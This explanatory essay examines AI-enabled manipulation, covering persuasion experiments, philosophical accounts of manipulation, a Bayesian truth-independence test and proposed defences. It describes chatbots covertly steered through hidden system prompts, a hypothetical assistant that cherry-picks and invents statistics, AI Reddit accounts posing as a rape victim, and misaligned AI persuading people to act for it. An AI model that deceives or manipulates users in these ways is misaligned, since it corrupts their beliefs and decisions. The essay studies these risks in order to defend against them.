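# Defences against AI-enabled manipulation: limiting persuasive capabilities or detecting manipulative rhetoric

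## How AI changes beliefs, and three proposed defences

AI-enabled manipulation is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do by unfair means. It is a form of persuasion, which is any attempt to change beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. People disagree about where fair persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Most of the concern is about chatbots, because a single chatbot can talk separately with millions of people, and experiments show that such conversations persuade people of false claims as well as true ones. Most proposed defences would make AI systems less persuasive, require their arguments to be accurate, or give people software that detects manipulative language.

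In a hypothetical case, a woman whose employer plans to automate her department asks a chatbot to help her draw up a budget. She is mildly against a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, and would rate the idea 35 out of 100. The company that runs the chatbot has instructed it to argue for the idea whenever a natural opening comes up, so it draws up the budget and adds that a basic income would cover the gap. When she asks whether people would stop working, it replies within seconds with 300 words containing eight statistics, all favourable. Six are correct but come from the trials that went best, and two are false. After a few more exchanges like this, she would rate the idea 50.

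The user is imaginary, but in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave a very similar instruction to a chatbot that more than a thousand people used in their daily lives.

### How a chatbot comes to argue

A large language model, the program underneath a chatbot, is a set of numbers (parameters) that a computer uses to predict how a text will continue. In *pretraining*, the developer runs an enormous body of writing through the model, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly after each prediction to improve the next one. The largest openly available model in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), was Meta's Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 15 trillion words and word fragments. After pretraining,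 a model has learned a great deal about the world and about how people argue, but it still only continues text.

*Post-training* turns the model into an assistant. The developer first gives it sample dialogues to imitate, a step called supervised fine-tuning. People then compare its answers and pick the ones they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well with the reward model, so it ends up producing whatever the raters liked. Beth Barnes, an AI researcher who later founded the evaluation group METR, warned in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that this kind of human feedback, if developers use it naively, yields systems that tell people what they want to hear.

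The last is the *system prompt*, instructions that the company running the chatbot places before each conversation and that users normally do not see. The company can change it in minutes. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues cite this as an example of how a company could steer its users through the system prompt or training, and note that a subtler attempt might go unnoticed.

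Each of these layers affects a model's persuasive capability, meaning how much it can change people's beliefs when it tries. Hackenburg and colleagues measured these effects in three experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models. The work was a collaboration between several universities and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Ten times more computation in pretraining was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points on a 100-point scale. Post-training could add more, and cheaply. The team built a reward model that predicted changes of belief instead of raters' preferences, had the chatbot draft at least twelve replies at every turn, and sent the one predicted to change beliefs most. This raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with a version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial system. Prompting a model to rely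 on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Information about the individual user added less than one point.

The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests this may be because a model that makes more and more claims eventually runs out of reliable ones.

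### Measuring a change of belief

All these scores come from the same basic design. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns them to either a chatbot instructed to persuade them or a control group, which usually chats with an AI about something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

The gap between a person's two ratings is that person's belief shift. On its own it proves little, since people often answer the same question differently the second time. The control group shows how much ratings drift anyway. Because chance alone decided who went where, the two groups start out alike on average, and the researchers can subtract:

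effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

If the first group finishes at 52 and the control group at 42, the effect is ten points. However, people who have just heard an argument may give the answer they think the researchers want, and the control group's chat about an unrelated topic does not correct for that. Follow-up surveys weeks later help, because the desire to please the researchers should not last that long.

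A ten-point effect is an average change in opinion, so it does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, compares it to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, chatting with the barman, and leaving lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine. The same average could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that a fifth of them moved fifty while the rest stayed put. Small average changes can matter a good deal when many people are near the middle. When Velez and colleagues had a chatbot argue openly about basic income, opinions moved by about half a point on a five-point scale, which was enough to shift support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points.

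### How persuasive current systems are

AISI's review *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (7 December 2026) is the broadest account of the evidence, covering two years of research, dozens of studies and more than 80,000 participants. One of its main findings is that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

The experiments behind that finding appear in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026). Participants rated one of ten British policy proposals, then exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. They chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours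 of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the human groups. The researchers then gave the debaters a coaching tool to practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still lost by 4.1 points.

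The unrestricted models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from volume. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

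People can change a rating without committing to anything, so AISI researchers also measured actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues recruited 14,779 British adults for experiments in which chatbots urged people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and pig welfare, without revealing that the aim was to persuade them. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate page. Those who talked to the persuasive chatbot were more likely to sign than those who chatted about a neutral topic, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

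For donations, the expert comparison used canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised giving by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. These sums are small, and people may be much harder to persuade to give away a month's wages.

In the petition experiments, the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. Packing the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions. It also raised signing by 16.2 points, but that was the smallest increase among the eight strategies. Emotional appeals, concrete plans and small escalating commitments all did at least slightly better. A defence that checks facts may therefore protect people's opinions more than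 their actions.

The effects on opinion also fade. In the earlier experiments on political persuasion, between 36 and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the expert comparison five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

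### From experiments to the world

Simon accepts that AI can persuade but doubts that this will make as much difference as many fear. In the experiments, researchers pay people to talk. Outside them, a persuader must first get people's attention, which Simon considers the hard part. The estimates he cites suggest only a moderate saving from AI. Including the cost of reaching voters, a campaign spends $48 to $75 for each voter it wins over with AI, compared with about $100 by traditional methods.

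The field experiment by Velez and colleagues is the best test of this argument so far. They built an assistant with web search and voice, let 3,160 American voters get used to it for four weeks, and then divided them into groups at random. In one group, the assistant spent eight weeks arguing against each user's view of basic income whenever the subject fitted. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). One openly persuasive conversation moved a different group by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the covert campaign shifted opinion by about 1 percentage point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

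The effect was small partly because 40% of the targeted users never had a conversation in which basic income came up, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. But passing remarks in chats about other subjects also had little effect. If the views of that 40% did not change at all, the other users' views would have moved by a little under 0.06 standard deviations, about a sixth of the change produced by one open conversation.

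In a less comforting side experiment, the same researchers paid users to discuss social media with the assistant, and told the assistant to present social media favourably to half of them. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. These users discussed the topic because they were paid to, but people ask chatbots about politics, money and health every day without payment. Simon's bottleneck, which most constrains strangers who want a hearing, hardly constrains an assistant whose user has just asked it a question.

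Evidence from actual campaigns mostly favours the sceptics. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of it in that year's American midterm elections and found very little. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that only 1.7% replied. Tadepalli also observes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted, but this is weaker evidence, since polls miss for many reasons and advertising differs from conversation.

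In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) gives the real-world record more weight than the experiments and rates AI's persuasiveness somewhere between that of the average person and the average professional. Linch also describes a case that suggests AI is more persuasive than this. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the accounts outperformed about 98% of human users. Some of them posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. Ethics rules keep such lies out of most experiments, so these may understate what an unscrupulous operator could do.

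A manipulator can also do serious harm without a mass audience, as when a fraudster or recruiter fails with nearly everyone but succeeds with a few. AISI's review describes state-linked groups that used AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, and extremists who used it to expand recruitment. The sceptics have a strong case against the fear that chatbots will soon swing whole electorates, but their case against these narrower dangers is much weaker.

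### Where to intervene

In 2021, before most of this evidence existed, Barnes listed several ways to intervene. Society could avoid building systems that are too good at persuasion, or limit the time people spend with AI. It could learn to distinguish systems that manipulate from systems that inform, and ban the manipulative ones or attach disclaimers to them. Engineers could build software that identifies manipulative content on a large scale, which individuals could use as a filter. People could also have simpler aids, such as a way to verify that they are talking to a human, or training in critical thinking. The list included both limiting persuasion and detecting manipulation, and did not suggest that anyone had to choose between them. Barnes separately recommended a norm of training models to be truthful and neutral.

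Three defences are under discussion. The first is to reduce a chatbot's persuasive capability, so that it changes people's minds less even when it tries. The second, the truth constraint, leaves a chatbot free to persuade but limits it to accurate claims. The third is a detector, software that judges whether a passage or conversation is manipulative and warns the reader.

The three defences would have affected the woman with the budget differently. A less persuasive chatbot might have answered her question about work in two sentences and returned to the budget. A truth constraint would have removed the two false statistics but might have left the six flattering ones. Misleading someone with true statements in this way is called paltering. A detector would have left the reply unchanged and added a warning, whose effect would have depended on whether it was accurate and whether she heeded it.

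## When a change of belief counts as manipulation

If the company had removed the two false statistics from the chatbot's reply to the woman with the budget, many people would still feel something was wrong with the conversation, but they would disagree about what. Some would object to the hidden instruction and others to the choice of favourable figures. Others might object that the chatbot would have argued just as well for a policy that was certain to fail.

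Each complaint matches a different account of manipulation, and these accounts lead to different conclusions about real cases. An outsider can check for manipulation under some accounts but not others.

### The truth-independence test

The complaint that the chatbot would have argued just as well for a bad policy can serve as a general test. Persuasion is suspect if it would have produced the belief whether or not the claim was true. A doctor who uses an X-ray to persuade a patient that her arm is broken passes this test, because an unbroken arm would have produced a different picture, while a salesman who would have praised any car on the lot fails it.

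An early version of this idea appears in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), an essay on political argument by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He distinguishes symmetric weapons, which work equally well for whoever uses them, from asymmetric ones, which favour the side that is right. Documentaries are symmetric. A health institute can make a moving film about a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make one about a man who got cancer from asbestos and recovered thanks to research the company sponsored. Alexander expects both films to convince people regardless of the facts if the film-makers are good. Logical debate is asymmetric because, when people do it properly, it can only prove things that are true.

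Alexander adds that this holds in ideal conditions, where everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise. That qualification matters for chatbots. A statistic looks like part of a logical argument, but it favours the truth only if the speaker is honest or the listener can check it. Otherwise, an invented figure persuades the listener as well as a real one.

In a discussion on an internet forum about AI, participants asked why brainwashing is worse than a quiet, rational chat, and whether the only difference is that brainwashing works better. One of them argued more generally that if an AI can convince any person of any belief under certain conditions, then those conditions do not limit its power, and the process is unlikely to track the truth. On this view, forbidding an AI to use threats or sleep deprivation would not be enough if it could still instil any belief in anyone through polite conversation.

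The argument has a gap, because a persuader that could convince people of anything might choose to argue only for what is true. A simple probability calculation shows how much depends on that choice.

### The test in probabilities

Suppose that a persuader convinces a listener of a claim with probability *a* if the claim is true and probability *b* if it is false. The listener starts out thinking that the claim has probability *p*. Having found the argument convincing, she should now give the claim a probability of

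*p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It is simpler with odds, because she just multiplies her earlier odds by *a*/*b*. That ratio measures how strongly her own conviction counts as evidence. Here is what it implies for a listener who starts at 50%.

| *a* (claim is true) | *b* (claim is false) | Strength, *a*/*b* | Justified probability once convinced |
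|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 91% |

If a persuader succeeds 80% of the time whether its claim is true or false, being persuaded gives her no reason to change her belief, however sure she feels. The persuader in the bottom row usually fails, but when it succeeds, she learns a lot about whether the claim is true.

A chatbot's persuasiveness is therefore separate from whether its success depends on the truth of its claims. If engineers halve its success rate for true and false claims alike, from 0.8 to 0.4, it will mislead fewer people, but the people it still convinces will have no better grounds for their new belief than before.

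The two properties are connected at the extreme, however. Since *a* cannot be greater than 1, the strength of the evidence cannot be greater than 1/*b*. If a persuader succeeds with half of its false claims, its success can justify raising a belief from 50% to at most 67%. As *b* approaches 1, the largest change that its success could justify shrinks to zero, which is the same conclusion as in the forum argument.

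So far the persuader's claim has been fixed, but in ordinary life the persuader also chooses what to argue for, and this is the gap in the forum argument. Suppose an AI convinces listeners 80% of the time, whether or not its claim is true, but takes up a claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.05 if it is false. A convincing argument from this AI is evidence of strength 18, enough to take the listener from 50% to about 95%. All of that strength comes from the AI's choice of claims, because its arguments are equally convincing for true and false ones. The listener is therefore relying on the AI's honesty and knowledge, neither of which she could confirm by studying the argument more closely.

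In the budget conversation, the company had told the chatbot which side to take, so the side it took was no evidence about basic income. The conversation could still have informed the woman if good arguments had been more likely to convince her than bad ones. A barrister also argues for whichever side pays, yet a jury that hears both sides may convict the guilty more often than the innocent. The woman heard only one side, from a system that could produce statistics much faster than she could check them.

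### When being convinced stops being evidence

People who know that a persuader can convince them of something whether or not it is true have good reason to stop listening. Alexander describes doing so in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young reader of pseudohistory, Alexander found Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* obviously correct. Rebuttals then made it seem foolish to believe Velikovsky, replies to those rebuttals made it seem foolish to believe the rebuttals, and this continued for several more rounds.

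Alexander broke out of the cycle by reading other cranks. They explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each case seemed practically proven, but at most one could be right. Readers can estimate their own *b* this way, since someone who finds four incompatible theories convincing knows that at least three false theories have convinced them. Alexander decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe about ancient history and to ignore arguments to the contrary, however good they sounded. Alexander notes that if false arguments are as convincing as true ones, the correct Bayesian response is to keep one's prior.

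This habit protects people from fraudsters and recruiters as well as from bad history, and Alexander thinks it is the right policy for most people most of the time. Its drawback is that only people who never acquire it can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong, though they are also more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths.

That loss would be greatest for experts. An expert who finds an argument in her own field convincing usually has decent evidence that it is correct, which is how strange new ideas come to be taken seriously. Say she gives a new theory a 5% chance, and that arguments in her field convince her 60% of the time when they are right and 10% of the time when they are wrong. A convincing paper should raise her estimate to 24%, which might justify a few months of work. If an AI could also convince her of wrong theories 60% of the time, the same paper should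 leave her at 5%, and she would be right to put it aside. The true theory would then go untested along with the false ones. Some people who worry about extremely persuasive AI therefore expect it to slow intellectual progress even if it never fools an expert, because experts would start to treat arguments in their own fields as Alexander treats pseudohistory.

An AI this persuasive would not necessarily be more knowledgeable than human experts, though it may be eventually. Being persuasive and being right are different skills, and developers can train the first more easily. To train for persuasion, as Barnes points out in *Risks from AI persuasion*, a developer only has to ask people whether the system persuaded them. To train for correct explanations, the developer needs specialists to check the content. Even if the AI were more knowledgeable, it would still matter whether human experts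 could learn from arguments, because someone would have to judge whether the AI's arguments reflected that knowledge. The damage would probably be smallest in fields with a check that does not depend on anyone's sense of conviction, such as a repeatable experiment or a computer-verifiable proof.

Barnes extends the point from individuals to whole societies. An idea's success now depends partly on whether it is true, but also on how aggressively its followers spread it and on a good deal of luck. Powerful persuasion would make aggressive promotion matter more relative to truth. People who feared manipulation by a rival's AI would have reason to keep themselves and their children away from anything that did not match their ideology. Barnes thinks that, at the extreme, this could produce isolated groups that can barely reason or cooperate with each other.

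It may also be hard to ignore the persuader. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will generally benefit from trusting what an AI tells them, unlike a salesman, and that the main difficulty will be noticing when something is off. Barnes describes an assistant that earns its user's trust on everyday questions, where mistakes show up quickly, so the user comes to rely on it for questions where they don't. Its *a*/*b* might be very high for train times and close to 1 for politics, and the user would have no easy way to find out.

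Current systems are far from being able to convince anyone of anything, so for now the argument about experts is a reason to track *a*/*b* as systems improve, rather than a description of present harm.

### Rival accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between coercion and rational persuasion. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but has failed to persuade her with reasons. He could charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. People might reasonably call any of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

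The popular view that manipulation bypasses reason is too narrow if taken literally. It would cover subliminal advertising, if that worked as people imagine, but none of Irving's tactics, because Tonya still does some thinking before she gives in. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed a milder version, in which an attempt to influence someone is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage their capacity for reflection and deliberation.

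Sunstein opens *Manipulation* with cases for the reader to sort. A hotel advertises rooms for "just $200 a night" and leaves out $90 of compulsory fees. A father urging his adult son to visit mentions the years he spent raising him and how little time he may have left. Sunstein wants to settle what counts as manipulation before asking whether it is wrong. He allows that it can be good, for instance when a doctor uses it to steer a patient away from a serious health risk.

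In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues that any account of manipulation based on bypassing or subverting reason must fail, because people can manipulate each other using only good arguments. In one of his examples, Jacques believes that without God life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James stands to inherit his money. James finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, who thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself. James tells no lies, exploits no bias and does nothing to cloud Jacques's thinking. If James is a manipulator, as most readers will feel, it is because of his reason for presenting the arguments.

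A second group of accounts defines manipulation as hidden influence. The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as influencing people in a way they are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits the chatbot's secret instruction well. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people also call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulative, even though these are not hidden. Some philosophers respond that only the manipulator's intentions have to be hidden.

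Other accounts focus on the manipulator's attitude. The most influential, according to Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, treats manipulation as trickery, meaning an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator regards as the proper norms of belief, desire or emotion. For example, an advertiser might try to stir up more fear than he thinks the facts deserve. Klenk rejects this account and has elsewhere argued that manipulators are indifferent to reasons, choosing a method because it works and not caring whether it also shows the other person good reasons. This view covers James, who would have used a bad argument just as happily if it had worked better.

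Indifference is the closest of these ideas to the truth-independence test, but it describes the speaker, whereas the test describes the whole process that produces the belief. James did not care whether God exists, but Jacques cared and reflected at length, so his conclusion may well have depended on the quality of the arguments. The test may therefore not count his change of belief as manipulation, even though his cousin was manipulating him.

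#### A definition written for AI

Definitions based on a speaker's intentions are hard to apply to chatbots, because many philosophers doubt that AI systems have intentions. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by defining manipulation by its likely effects. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and Susser was a co-author.

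AI output is persuasive when it is likely to change or reinforce a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. Rational persuasion does this by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation does it by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's autonomy or the quality of their decisions.

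El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. Rational persuasion involves no process harm, but its outcome can still be harmful, as when an AI gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily and they go on to develop an eating disorder. Manipulation involves process harm even when the outcome is good. The researchers focus on the process, partly because people agree about it more readily and partly because outcomes have many other causes. For example, advice to count calories could help one user but endanger another who is already underweight.

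The framework lists specific mechanisms of manipulation, including flattery, false claims of expertise, fearmongering and cherry-picking. It treats personalisation as fairly harmless in itself, since a good argument should suit its audience. Its developers concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite solid evidence on the benefits of exercise and shame a client about his body in the same session.

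#### Why manipulation does not require a false belief

Manipulation can work without causing false beliefs, so accuracy is not a complete defence against it. *Manipulation and Deception* (Cohen, 2018) rejects the idea that manipulation must involve deception, and cites open emotional manipulation, in which the target sometimes actively cooperates. If Irving sulks until Tonya gives way, she may understand perfectly well what he is doing and why. El-Sayed and colleagues likewise note that one can exploit people's emotions without giving them a false belief.

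Most of Cohen's paper is about a different category, in which manipulation does cause a false belief but nobody has asserted anything false. A drug company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm, and customers come to think they are stronger than a rival's orange pills, which are otherwise identical. A homeowner makes the house smell of fresh pine, and buyers overestimate its value. Nobody has asserted anything false in these cases because a colour or a smell can't be true or false. Cohen argues that deception feeds false information to a person's judgement, while manipulation interferes with how the judgement works. True information can also interfere, and Cohen mentions disclosures so detailed that the reader predictably can't follow them. This is a fair worry about chatbots that can make dozens of checkable claims in one conversation.

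Writers disagree about where to draw the line between deception and manipulation. Sunstein counts advertising an airline ticket at $199 without mentioning a further $100 in fees as deception, even though it involves no lie. Whether an act is called deception or manipulation affects how much blame to assign. Cohen thinks that deception always needs a justification but that a great deal of manipulation is innocent, such as smiling to ease a conversation or waiting for a good moment to ask a favour. El-Sayed and colleagues follow the more common view that manipulation is always wrong to some degree, even if other considerations can outweigh it.

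Cohen defends the blue pills partly on the grounds that a pill has to be some colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample to a similar defence of nudges. Passengers on a crowded subway train cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, a chatbot has to mention some facts before others, but it does not follow that its operator may choose the order that best serves the operator.

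### Four hard cases

The accounts agree about crude lies and subliminal tricks used for bad ends, but disagree about harder examples. The table gives the most natural verdict under each account on whether each case is manipulation. The truth-independence column instead gives the verdict on whether the belief is truth-independent.

| Case | Truth-independence | Failure to engage reflection | Hidden influence | Indifference to reasons | Exploiting biases or misrepresenting |
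|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true belief instilled covertly | Depends who chose the message | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| True statements arranged to mislead | Almost entirely | Unclear | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| A teacher who would have taught any syllabus | Depends who wrote it | No | No | Unclear | No |
| A guilt-laden appeal for a donation | Does not apply | Partly | No | Usually | Usually |

If subliminal messages really worked, a health agency could use them to convince cinema audiences that smoking causes cancer. The technique would work just as well for a falsehood, so it would fail the truth-independence test. But if the agency only used messages that its scientists had confirmed, the audience's beliefs would depend on the truth, through the scientists' checks. The agency as a whole would then pass the test, though most people would still say that it had manipulated its audience.

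Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, gives a more ordinary example. Anna is arguing with Bob about abortion and sincerely believes that her pro-choice position is right. She withholds some true facts about fetal development because she thinks Bob would mistakenly take them as evidence against it. If Anna's belief is well founded, she is leading Bob to the truth. Breakey still considers this manipulation, because Bob has not agreed to let her manage his evidence and because her method would stop working if she told him about it. The health agency and Anna both show that someone can manipulate people into beliefs that track the truth, so the truth-independence test cannot define manipulation.

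The test works much better on true statements arranged to mislead. Suppose researchers have run 20 independent trials of a policy, each with a 60% chance of a good result if the policy works and a 40% chance if it does not. A chatbot reports six good results and does not mention the other 14.

A listener who assumes that these are the only trials should multiply her odds by 1.5 for each of them, which takes her from 50% to 92%. But a chatbot picking six good results from 20 trials would usually find enough even if the policy did not work. The chance of at least six good results is 99.8% if the policy works and 87% if it does not, so the report should multiply her odds by only 1.14, which takes her from 50% to 53%. Every statement was true, but almost all of the change in her belief was truth-independent. The full results would have justified a probability of about 84% if 12 of the 20 trials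 were good, and about 16% if eight were.

The other accounts have more trouble here, because the listener may reflect carefully on what she hears and none of the six figures is false. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives the selective use of facts as an example of why there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. Breakey's answer depends on what the listener can expect. Jurors know that lawyers leave things out, and customers know that salespeople do, so neither can complain of this kind of manipulation. Breakey also excuses speakers who only have time for their best points. Neither excuse applies to the chatbot with the budget, because the woman took it for a neutral assistant and it had room for eight statistics.

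Some teachers would teach whatever the syllabus contained, and most pupils would believe them. Considered alone, such a teacher is a truth-independent persuader, yet hardly anyone would call an ordinary chemistry lesson manipulative. The natural explanation is that the people who wrote the syllabus checked it, so the pupils' beliefs depend on the truth indirectly. If a ministry rewrote the syllabus to suit the government, the lessons would count as manipulative even if the teacher behaved in exactly the same way.

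Chatbots resemble this teacher because what they teach depends heavily on what their developers chose to reward. Barnes imagines some AI tutors that are excellent at giving the approved explanation but poor at answering unusual questions, and others that a state has tuned to instil an ideology. Pupils could not tell from a lesson which kind they had. Anyone applying the truth-independence test therefore has to look at everything that shaped the conversation, including the company and its instructions.

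An appeal to buy or donate, such as "Please give a pound to this charity", is a request, and requests are neither true nor false, so *a* and *b* have no meaning. The test can still apply to claims that support the request, such as how many children a pound would vaccinate. It can't be used to judge whether a father manipulates his child by saying, accurately, that he may not have long to live. One could replace truth with something like "the person would endorse this choice after calm reflection", but that implicitly adopts Sunstein's account. Accounts that treat manipulation as pressure, another family in the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey, handle these cases most easily.

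Questions of value raise a similar problem. A reader of Barnes's essay commented that defence against persuasion will be hardest in philosophy, because nobody knows what makes a philosophical explanation correct. Many political questions are partly about values. Trials can investigate whether a basic income makes people work less, but they cannot settle whether a country should accept somewhat less work in return for less poverty. No experiment could measure how often a chatbot convinces people of the right answer to that second question.

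### What outsiders can check

Several of the accounts depend on facts about the speaker's mind. To show that Anna manipulated Bob, we have to know that she thought of the facts about fetal development and deliberately withheld them. The trickery account depends on which norms the speaker considers proper, and the indifference account depends on what the speaker cares about. With a chatbot, the best available evidence is often the system prompt. It would settle the budget case, but only for someone who could read it.

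El-Sayed and colleagues' definition needs no such access, and neither does a draft European ban they quote, which covered manipulative techniques with either the "objective" or the "effect" of materially distorting behaviour. A reader with only the text can look for threats, flattery or false urgency, and can check whether the factual claims are correct. But they cannot tell from the text what the chatbot left out, such as whether the researchers ran only the six good trials or 20 in total.

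The philosopher Alan Strudler suggests that influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works. Researchers could test for this by telling half of the participants about the chatbot's instruction and seeing whether the effect disappears in that group.

Truth-independence is also measurable, at least for factual claims. Researchers can have an AI argue for true and false versions of the same claims, then compare how far people's beliefs shift. If people move as far towards the false versions as towards the true ones, the shift is no evidence that a claim is true. Researchers can run this test without judging what the AI intended or whether its tone was fair.

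Because researchers using this method decide which side the AI takes, they learn how well it persuades people of false claims but not how often it would argue for such claims in ordinary use. That propensity depends on the developer's training and the operator's instructions. The result is also an average over many conversations, so it can show that a system is a poor guide to the truth but not that a particular reply was manipulative. A detector has to judge particular replies, so it must rely on features visible in the text.

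## The case for making AI less persuasive

Making AI less persuasive would protect people without anyone having to judge individual replies or agree on what counts as manipulation, because nobody can misuse an ability that a system does not have. The protection would apply whether the danger came from a company's hidden instruction, a fraudster, or an AI pursuing a goal its developers never intended. If the woman with the budget had been using a chatbot that could move people by only a point or two, the company's instruction would have achieved little.

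This argument assumes that people are bad at protecting themselves from manipulation, though there is some reason to expect the opposite. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes points out that our ancestors gained from manipulating others and lost from being manipulated, so evolution should have left few easy ways for a stranger to change our behaviour in a short conversation.

The experiments are less reassuring. In the comparison with expert persuaders, participants hardly noticed when the AI told them false things. The AI's lead over human persuaders was only a little smaller among people who knew relatively more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). When Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants into 49 groups by demographics, politics and psychology, the AI was clearly ahead in 45 of them.

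People may even lower their guard when they know that they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with a language model that argued against their initial view. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot, and others thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less, and the model persuaded them more. In pilot studies, people said that an AI has no real opinions or that its position is hard-coded, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind. People might resist more when the subject is abortion rather than exercise, but the result suggests that telling users they are talking to an AI will not do much to protect them.

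### Tools that argue for any conclusion

Since before today's chatbots existed, some people who study AI risk have worried about software that could produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion a user chose, including a moral one, tailored to an audience the user described. Once such tools were common, anyone who joined a discussion would run some risk of a stranger's software changing their values. Listeners might do best to ignore arguments and go by whether the speaker seemed to be a friend, as some people suspect most humans already do.

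The tool could be a chatbot, an analyser that works out which messages succeed with which groups, a news feed that selects what people read, or a coach that tells a human what to say next. Small improvements could compound. If a slogan spread 10% better each time people passed it on, it would have nearly seven times the reach after 20 rounds. The groups with the most money and data would probably have the best tools, and the world might end up with fewer, stronger ideologies. If every side had equally good tools, the side with the better case might win more often, but experience with widespread internet use gives little reason to expect this.

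Hackenburg and colleagues gave the elite debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, but the debaters became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which the researchers could not distinguish from no improvement. A coach that advised them during the conversation might have helped more, but the AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write, so a human who still had to type everything would probably have gained only part of that advantage.

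Persuasion also matters to people who worry about losing control of AI. As Tadepalli notes, a system that could not yet do much on its own might convince humans to act for it. Tadepalli also found hardly any sign of AI persuasion in real campaigns, so the case for limits rests mainly on what better systems might do.

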